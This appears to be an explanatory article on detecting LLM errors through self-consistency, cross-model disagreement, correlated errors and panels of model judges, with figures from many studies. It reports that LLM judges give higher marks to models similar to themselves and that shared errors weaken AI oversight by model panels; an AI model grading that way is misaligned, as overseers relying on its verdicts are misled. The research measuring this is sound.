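Errors become much rarer as agreement rises in the first three columns, but agreement is almost useless as a warning of error in the last, for gpt-oss-20B. The standard method had produced garbled output from this model, so Jerge and Evans fed back values from a different layer. The model then scored only 37% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. Its agreement results may therefore reflect the workaround more than the model.

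Jerge and Evans write that unanimity cuts error rates from 40–70% to below 15%. The 40–70% range is for questions with little agreement; ordinary single answers had error rates of 27% to 38% on GSM8K. On MMLU, the error rate for unanimous answers was 15% or higher for three of the five models. It is also unclear whether the noise matters much. Taking the majority of five ordinary answers raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.0% to 76.4%, and adding noise raised it only to 78.2%.

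Agreement between runs can also help identify correct answers from agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Llama were right 87–88% of the time when three runs agreed, 6 to 14 percentage points above their overall accuracy. Their runs agreed on 54–62% of tasks. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy was 73% on tasks where all runs agreed, only one point higher than its overall 72%.

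### When a model repeats its mistake

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it makes every time. Tan and colleagues measured this in 2025, as Althoubi (2026) recounts in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. They drew fifteen answers per question and separated errors that the model repeated in every sample from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with an AUROC of 0.46. An AUROC below 0.5 makes sense here because a repeated error has the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary a little.

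The questions in TruthfulQA cover common misconceptions, which models learn from people and then reproduce with confidence. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy on this benchmark averaged 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58.

A more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A model counts as wrong on a question if the most common of its 50 answers is wrong.

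| Model | Wrong overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong in those cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but keeping only its high-agreement answers reduced the error rate by just four points. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options, not their content. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using known model versions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent.

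These are 2025 models. Ding also ran an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and found the same overconfidence in the most capable model. Opus 4.7 is the newest model in any of these experiments.

Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, and this may make their errors more uniform. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. Separate reasoning and ordinary models also differ in training, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers to a problem, four of them "12" and two "15", 7 of the 15 possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.47.

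Reasoning raised this probability on all five benchmarks for both models. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of maths problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which both modes erred at least twice, so it was not just because the reasoning mode got different problems wrong. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but is more likely to repeat each one when asked again.

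The probabilities a model assigns to its own words could in principle reveal a repeated error, if the model keeps giving an answer to which it assigns only moderate probability, but they can also mislead. For Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability was a sign of correctness when reasoning was off but of error when it was on.

### Comparing a model with its peers

A different model may not make the same mistake. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles*, an early study, found that disagreement among several models improved on a single model's probabilities. The most thorough recent test is by Hamidieh and colleagues, who used five models from different developers: Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

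They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how similar two answers are. The scores for a model on a question are:

aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the set of models

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

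Suppose a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.98, but their average similarity to the set's answers is 0.60. Aleatoric uncertainty is 0.02, total uncertainty is 0.40 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.38. The model is consistent, but it is at odds with the others. If its own answers had a similarity of only 0.65, total uncertainty would still be 0.40 but epistemic uncertainty would be 0.05. (This is a different calculation from the mutual-information split, though it uses the same terms.)

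The five models answered 100 prompts from each of ten datasets, which covered question answering, school maths, translation and summarisation. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers per prompt for both methods. They calculated aleatoric uncertainty from ten answers by one model and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five.

| Dataset | Task | Aleatoric AUROC | Total AUROC |
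| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several documents | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 | German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty scored higher on all ten datasets, and it did better in 42 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. It also did better for larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

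The gains on CoQA and WMT16 are less certain than the gain on HotpotQA because they are based on fewer errors. Each model made only three to nine errors on the 100 prompts from each of those two datasets, compared with about 30 to 40 on HotpotQA.

Llama-3-70B, the LLM judge that marked the answers, gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on 98 of 100 items. The researchers checked its verdicts on 100 answers to trivia and misconception questions and disagreed with fewer than 6%. That is good enough for HotpotQA, but for a dataset with five errors per hundred answers, a few wrong verdicts could change the AUROC considerably.

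A higher AUROC also did not always make much practical difference. When the system withheld the most uncertain fifth of its answers on HotpotQA, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with aleatoric uncertainty. Using total instead of aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and lowered it by 2 points on TruthfulQA. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which covers every possible cut-off, improved on every dataset.

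Epistemic uncertainty on its own was often a poor warning, with an average AUROC of 0.52 on AmbigQA and 0.53 on NQ-open, two other question-answering datasets. This is partly because the score subtracts the model's own variation, so a model whose answers vary gets a low score even though it is often wrong. Epistemic uncertainty was most useful where the model was consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier systems used a second model only when the first gave varying answers, so they would miss errors that the first model makes consistently.

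### Where disagreement between models works best

Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models helped most when the models had similar strengths. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions that both got right by the number that at least one got right, and averaged the results to measure redundancy. Across datasets, the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of +0.72 with redundancy and −0.72 with the extra accuracy that could be gained by always picking a model that was right.

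Disagreement is a good warning of error only if it is rare when the answer is right. If a question has one right answer and all the models usually know it, right answers match and wrong ones tend to differ. If each model knows different things, a model that is right will often be contradicted by others that are wrong. Two good summaries of the same article can also differ in both wording and content, as can two good answers to an ambiguous question.

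This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is modest evidence for it. The correlation is based on about ten datasets, and redundancy is hard to separate from how easy a dataset is, since models that are right 95% of the time must be right on mostly the same questions. The two most redundant datasets, CoQA and WMT16, are also the ones with very few errors.

### A second model's surprise

Models can also disagree without the second one writing an answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana have a second model read the first model's answer and measure how unexpected it finds each token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, is:

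surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p*ₜ is the probability the second model gives to token *t* after reading the question and the part of the answer before it. For a one-token answer, surprise is 1/*p*, so a probability of 0.5 gives 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. For longer answers, surprise is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

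Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs drawn from seven open models, from Gemma-3-270M to Llama-3-8B, on up to 2,000 questions per benchmark. On MMLU, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. Surprise outperformed the first model's entropy and perplexity for 12 of the 15 pairs.

Surprise did less well on TriviaQA. When the models had a passage to read, its average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.73 for the first model's entropy. The first model's own perplexity, which is higher when the model gave its answer a lower probability, also did better than surprise for several pairs. For answers from Llama-3-8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for Mistral-7B's surprise and 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B's. For Mistral's answers, Qwen's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85.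 Wording may be one cause, because a second model can give a low probability to a correct answer that it would phrase differently.

Gorbett and Jana also compared surprise with other signals for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points.

| Average AUROC | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model's entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
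| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's entropy while reading | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model's answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Checking whether the two final answers differ worked at least as well as surprise on every benchmark, and far better on GSM8K. Answers on GSM8K include up to 256 tokens of working, which the second model reads before it reaches the result, so a wrong number may seem to follow from a wrong calculation. A model that solves the problem itself is not influenced by that working. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked badly, with an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU.

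### Disagreement or a better checker

If the second model is much more accurate than the first, its answers work like an imperfect answer key. Some of the best results come from such pairs. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 90% of the problems and Llama-3.2-1B on 37%, and disagreement between them predicted the smaller model's errors with an AUROC of 0.985. When Llama-3-8B (61% accurate) checked Mistral-7B (54%), the AUROC was 0.815, slightly below the 0.828 that semantic entropy achieved with Mistral alone.

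Gorbett and Jana tested whether surprise works better when the second model is more accurate than the first by a wider margin. It did on TriviaQA with a passage, where the rank correlation between the margin and the AUROC was 0.63. On MMLU the correlation was only 0.12, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of similar size. They concluded that models from different families can check each other on multiple-choice knowledge questions without a stronger model.

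The reported figures support a narrower conclusion. The MMLU correlation leaves out the two pairs with almost equal accuracy, for which surprise had an AUROC of only 0.58. Including them raises the correlation to 0.32, which could still be due to chance with 15 pairs. Grouping the pairs by the second model's accuracy instead of the margin shows a much clearer pattern.

| Second model | Its accuracy on MMLU | Pairs | AUROC of its surprise |
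| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 6 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 5 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 56% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 2 | 0.56 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42% | 1 | 0.57 |

The pattern holds even for the same set of answers. When the first model was Gemma-3-270M, the AUROC was 0.83 with Qwen2.5-7B as the checker and 0.57 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, although both checkers were far more accurate than Gemma. The checker therefore has to be good at the task, not just much better than a very weak model. OLMo's low figure may have another cause, since its probabilities also did not predict its own errors on MMLU.

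No checker in these pairs was less accurate than the model it checked. Hamidieh and colleagues tested less accurate checkers on TriviaQA and found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved detection of Qwen2.5-32B's errors. But on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of their five models, comparing it with the others lowered the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.73 to 0.63.

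*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compares larger models with ordinary peers as checkers on 500 MMLU questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, consistency across 100 samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.65. Agreement with two larger models, Mistral-Small-22B and Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.79, even after the researchers changed the order of the answer options. A typical pair of peers was not significantly better than the 100 samples. The gain varied among the five models tested and was absent for Phi-3-mini.

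Disagreement thus provides some warning of error beyond what the other model's correct answers explain, but much of its value comes from that model's competence. The other model must also make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was still wrong on 23% of the GPQA questions on which it was unanimous.

If the checker is clearly more accurate, a team might do better to use its answers. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, the calculation that gives the checker's surprise also shows which letter it rates most likely. Surprise makes more sense for long answers, which take a model less computation to read than to write, and when the team can have the stronger model answer only some questions. Gorbett and Jana tested how much of the accuracy gap between the two models is recovered by passing the most surprising answers' questions to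 the stronger model, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. Choosing questions at random would recover half. Choosing those with the most surprise recovered 80% on MMLU and 63% on GSM8K, compared with 55% and 58% when choosing by the first model's entropy.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work per question | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own entropy or perplexity | Almost none | Its token probabilities |
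| Second model's surprise | A second model reads the answer | The second model's token probabilities |
| Different final answers | A second model writes an answer | Text only |
| Answer instability | Four more answers from the same model | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Usually five to ten answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only |
| Hamidieh and colleagues' total uncertainty | Five to ten answers spread over five models, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only |
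| NoisyCoconut | Five lines of reasoning | The model's internal values |

Gorbett and Jana estimate that having the second model write an answer takes between one and *T* times as much compute as having it read one, where *T* is the length of the answer in tokens. The difference is therefore negligible for a single-letter answer but can be large for a page of reasoning. Semantic entropy with ten answers takes at least ten times as much compute as a single reading.

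Loading several models also takes time. In a test on TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 244 seconds to get ten answers per question from one model and 392 seconds to get two from each of five models on the same graphics processor. With five processors working in parallel, the five-model method took about 78 seconds.

Sampling more answers from the same model helps less than using answers from different models. In another comparison on TriviaQA, raising the number of answers from five to twenty increased the average AUROC for predicting errors from a model's own variation from 0.74 to 0.77. Using one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89.

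## Experiments on errors that models share

Comparing two models' answers can reveal an error only when the models don't both make it. Public leaderboards keep each model's answer to every question, so researchers can count how often two models give the same wrong answer. The more often this happens, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is right.

### How often wrong answers match

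Kim, Garg and colleagues ran the largest such study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

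When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Helm questions have four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 12.7%, which is lower because most of those questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance.

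This baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. Suppose instead that one wrong option attracts 75% of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 15% and 10%. Two models choosing independently at those rates would pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time (0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.01), so a 60% match rate doesn't prove that models learned their mistakes from the same source. The cause makes little difference, though, to someone who treats a match as a sign that the answer is right.

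The match rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, but Kim and colleagues report other figures from which we can estimate this. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 69% of all questions, and on 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. These figures imply that at least one model is wrong on about 41% of questions, and that both give the same wrong answer on about 10%. About one in seven of their matching answers is therefore wrong.

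| | Helm | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching answers that are wrong (estimate) | 14% | 33% |
| The same, if errors were independent and evenly spread | 5% | 15% |

These models answered only about 71% and 46% of the questions correctly, so matching answers from current models would be wrong less often. Matching answers were wrong two to three times as often as they would have been if the models' errors were independent, and this ratio is more informative than the error rate itself.

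Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes two models' errors alike. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also matched more. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while the rate was about 14 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accurate models may match more partly because they miss only the hardest questions, which could have more tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty, or for wrong answers that are nearly right.

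Two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a copy of the data, lists the same accuracy for both, 0.7799. Most likely, one model or one set of answers appears under two names. Using the two as independent raters would in effect count one rater twice.

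In the résumé task, an error was the gap between a model's rating and a human's, and different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is hard to interpret because every model's error is measured from the same human rating. If the human was too harsh on a résumé, all the models seem too generous. Even if two models and the human made independent errors of the same typical size, the models' measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5.

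Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, but applying to more firms helps less when the firms' models agree. In a second simulation, where each firm hired one person, firms did best at hiring the highest-rated applicants when they used each developer's latest model. These models were more alike than randomly chosen ones but also more accurate, so accuracy can matter more than diversity.

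The match rate varied widely in later studies of particular tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when models could decline to choose, their wrong decisions matched less often than the one-third expected by chance. Without that option, wrong decisions by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched more than 75% of the time, compared with the one-half expected by chance.

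### A coefficient that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Kappa does not correct for this, because it calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In a multiple-choice test, the labels only mark the positions of the answers, which the test's writers could shuffle. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, kappa's chance agreement is about 0.25 whether the models are good or bad.

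Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a coefficient called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to measure how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

1. Observed agreement: for each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add the products. This is how often they would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Average the result over all questions.
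2. Chance agreement: find the average probability that each model gives to the right option, *a*₁ and *a*₂. If the models were independent, both would be right with probability *a*₁*a*₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). With *k* options, and wrong answers spread evenly, the wrong answers would match 1/(*k* − 1) of the time. Chance agreement is therefore *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).
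3. CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), the same form as kappa.

If a model's probabilities are unavailable, its chosen answer gets a probability of 1, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the models' accuracies. The table uses this version for a test with four options.

| Two models | Matching answers | Kappa | CAPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each 50% accurate, independent errors | 33% | 0.11 | 0 |
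| Each 90% accurate, independent errors | 81% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each 80% accurate, both wrong on 10% of questions, with the same wrong answer on 6% | 76% | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Kappa is highest for the second pair, whose errors are independent, while CAPA is above zero only for the pair in the third row, which shares errors. Those two models are both right on 70% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 6%, so they agree on 76%. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 0.653, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653).

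Goel and colleagues give an example with probabilities, in which two models answer two questions with two options each.

| Right answer | First model's probabilities of A and B | Second model's probabilities of A and B | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

Observed agreement is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.21. Both models favour A on both questions, so comparing only their chosen answers would show no difference between them.

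Using probabilities makes CAPA depend on how confident the models are. For example, a model that is right on 80% of two-option questions makes exactly the same mistakes as a copy of itself. CAPA between the two is 0.94 if they always give their chosen answer a probability of 0.99, but only 0.03 if they always give it 0.6. An increase in CAPA could therefore mean that models have become more confident, so it is worth checking the version that uses only chosen answers.

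### Stronger models and similar judges

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose in all 14 subjects. The trend also appeared when they compared only the models' chosen answers, so greater confidence does not explain it.

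The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. Goel and colleagues also checked whether hard questions explained the trend. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same average similarity in every group, with a slight rise on the hardest questions.

Similarity between two models affects how one grades the other. Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. They measured the models' similarity and accuracy separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% compared with 41%).

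Averaged across judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since a good judge is more similar to good models and should also give them higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after human recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could produce it without any preference for a familiar style, because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on Helm, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

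### Nine judges on disputed items

Kohli measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of model judges. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the ChaosNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. ChaosNLI has labels from 100 people per item, and the reference label was the one that most people chose.

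The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31).

To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli divided the items into thirds by how much the people disagreed about them. Within each third, he calculated how often each judge gave each label to items with a given reference label. He then simulated the panel 10,000 times per item, drawing each judge's vote independently at those rates. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of items, the real majority on 72.0%, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%.

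Kohli repeated the test on two other parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted for independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI items | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI items | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| ChaosNLI, AlphaNLI items | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
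| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, one judge did better than the whole panel. A team would need some reference labels to identify that judge, but might then get better results by using it alone.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting judges by accuracy, which requires reference labels, raised accuracy on the MNLI items only to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed about 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that chose weights to offset the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on the AlphaNLI items from 88.7% to 86.2%.

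Varying the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a single model's errors more uniform.

A panel can outperform its best member even when its members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt judged labels for online shopping data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge.

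### Choosing models from different families

People often choose judges from different developers to reduce shared errors, but this helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models' errors had a correlation of 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective votes to 1.93. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

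In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one, an error that their agreement hides. In part of the study, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

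A checker from another family may make more errors of its own, which can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. Shared errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, so testing the particular pair on labelled items is more useful than choosing by brand.

### What a split vote reveals

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Accuracy generally fell as the vote became closer.

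| Vote | Items | Majority right | Predicted for independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |
| Votes for all three labels | 111 | 54% | – |

Disagreement therefore still helps find errors. The majority was wrong on 280 items, 251 of which had split votes. A person who checked every split vote would see 90% of the errors, but would have to read 68% of the items. Ranking the items by how divided the judges were gives an AUROC of about 0.72, similar to many signals researchers have tested on question answering.

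Unanimity is a much weaker sign of correctness than it would be if the judges were independent. One unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, compared with the about one in 5,000 expected from independent judges. A single dissenting vote is also a stronger warning than independence implies, because the majority was wrong on about a fifth of the items with an 8–1 vote.

### Models that agree with each other more than with people

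In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task that requires more interpretation. The task was to label why the student had gone wrong in each of 100 wrong or incomplete answers from online maths lessons. The possible labels were uncertainty, confusion with another problem, choosing the wrong operation, a gap in understanding, a slip in carrying out the right method, and "not applicable" for cases with too little evidence. Two researchers labelled the answers separately, then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion without seeing the models' labels.

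| Comparison | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the final human labels | 0.597 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the final human labels | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the final human labels | 0.524 |
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |

Taking the models' majority label did not help, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.568. Using a stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at maximum reasoning effort did not help either, and its kappa was 0.594.

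Whatever the human label was, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in understanding. They also used "not applicable" for only 9–10% of items, compared with 21% in the human labels. In one case, a student had stated two division facts correctly before the transcript became unclear. The researchers found too little evidence for a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding. A tutor who trusted the models' agreement might reteach something the student already knew.

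Part of the gap between 0.77 and 0.59 may come from the method. Each model's label was the majority of three runs, which removes some random variation, while each researcher labelled an item once. The models also received the same 17 worked examples. Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many cases that were hard to tell apart, so the kappas do not measure agreement on ordinary lessons. With only 100 items, the confidence intervals are wide, and only six items had "slip" as their final label. The models' shared tendency to underuse "not applicable" is better supported, because it was statistically significant for each model.

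### Hard questions

Two models with nothing in common may still fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that studies such as those by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues can mistake this for a special similarity between models. Jo and colleagues reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then predicts how often the model will be right. Most of the extra correlation disappeared once the predictions included difficulty, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

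However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the data shares a misconception, the method attributes their shared errors entirely to the question's difficulty. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. They concluded that their experiments could not show whether the Helm models are really alike or only face the same hard questions.

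For someone deciding whether to trust matching answers, it matters more which wrong answers models give when they fail. *LLMs as a Jury* separates shared difficulty, which makes models fail on the same questions, from a shared attractor, which draws them to the same wrong answer. Only the attractor hides errors from someone comparing the answers. Jo and colleagues estimated a difficulty for each answer option, so their analysis also counts a popular wrong option as difficulty. Attributing a correlation to difficulty in this sense does not make agreement more trustworthy.

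Kohli's test has the advantage of using disagreement among people to measure how difficult each item is. He split the items into thirds by that measure and randomly shuffled each judge's errors within each third. This keeps each judge's error rate in that third but breaks any link between judges on particular items. If shared difficulty explained the correlation, shuffling should have left it about the same. Instead, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.39.

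Items within the same third could still differ a lot in difficulty. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 that each item had received. The simulated people's errors could be correlated only because some items divided people more than others. These panels were worth 5.79 effective votes on the MNLI items, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. Difficulty for people, even measured item by item, therefore accounts for only a small part of the models' correlation of 0.39. The rest could still come from items that are hard for models but easy for people, and a team relying on models would need to worry about those too.

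### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, good models will seem to make the same mistake. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those seven questions, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

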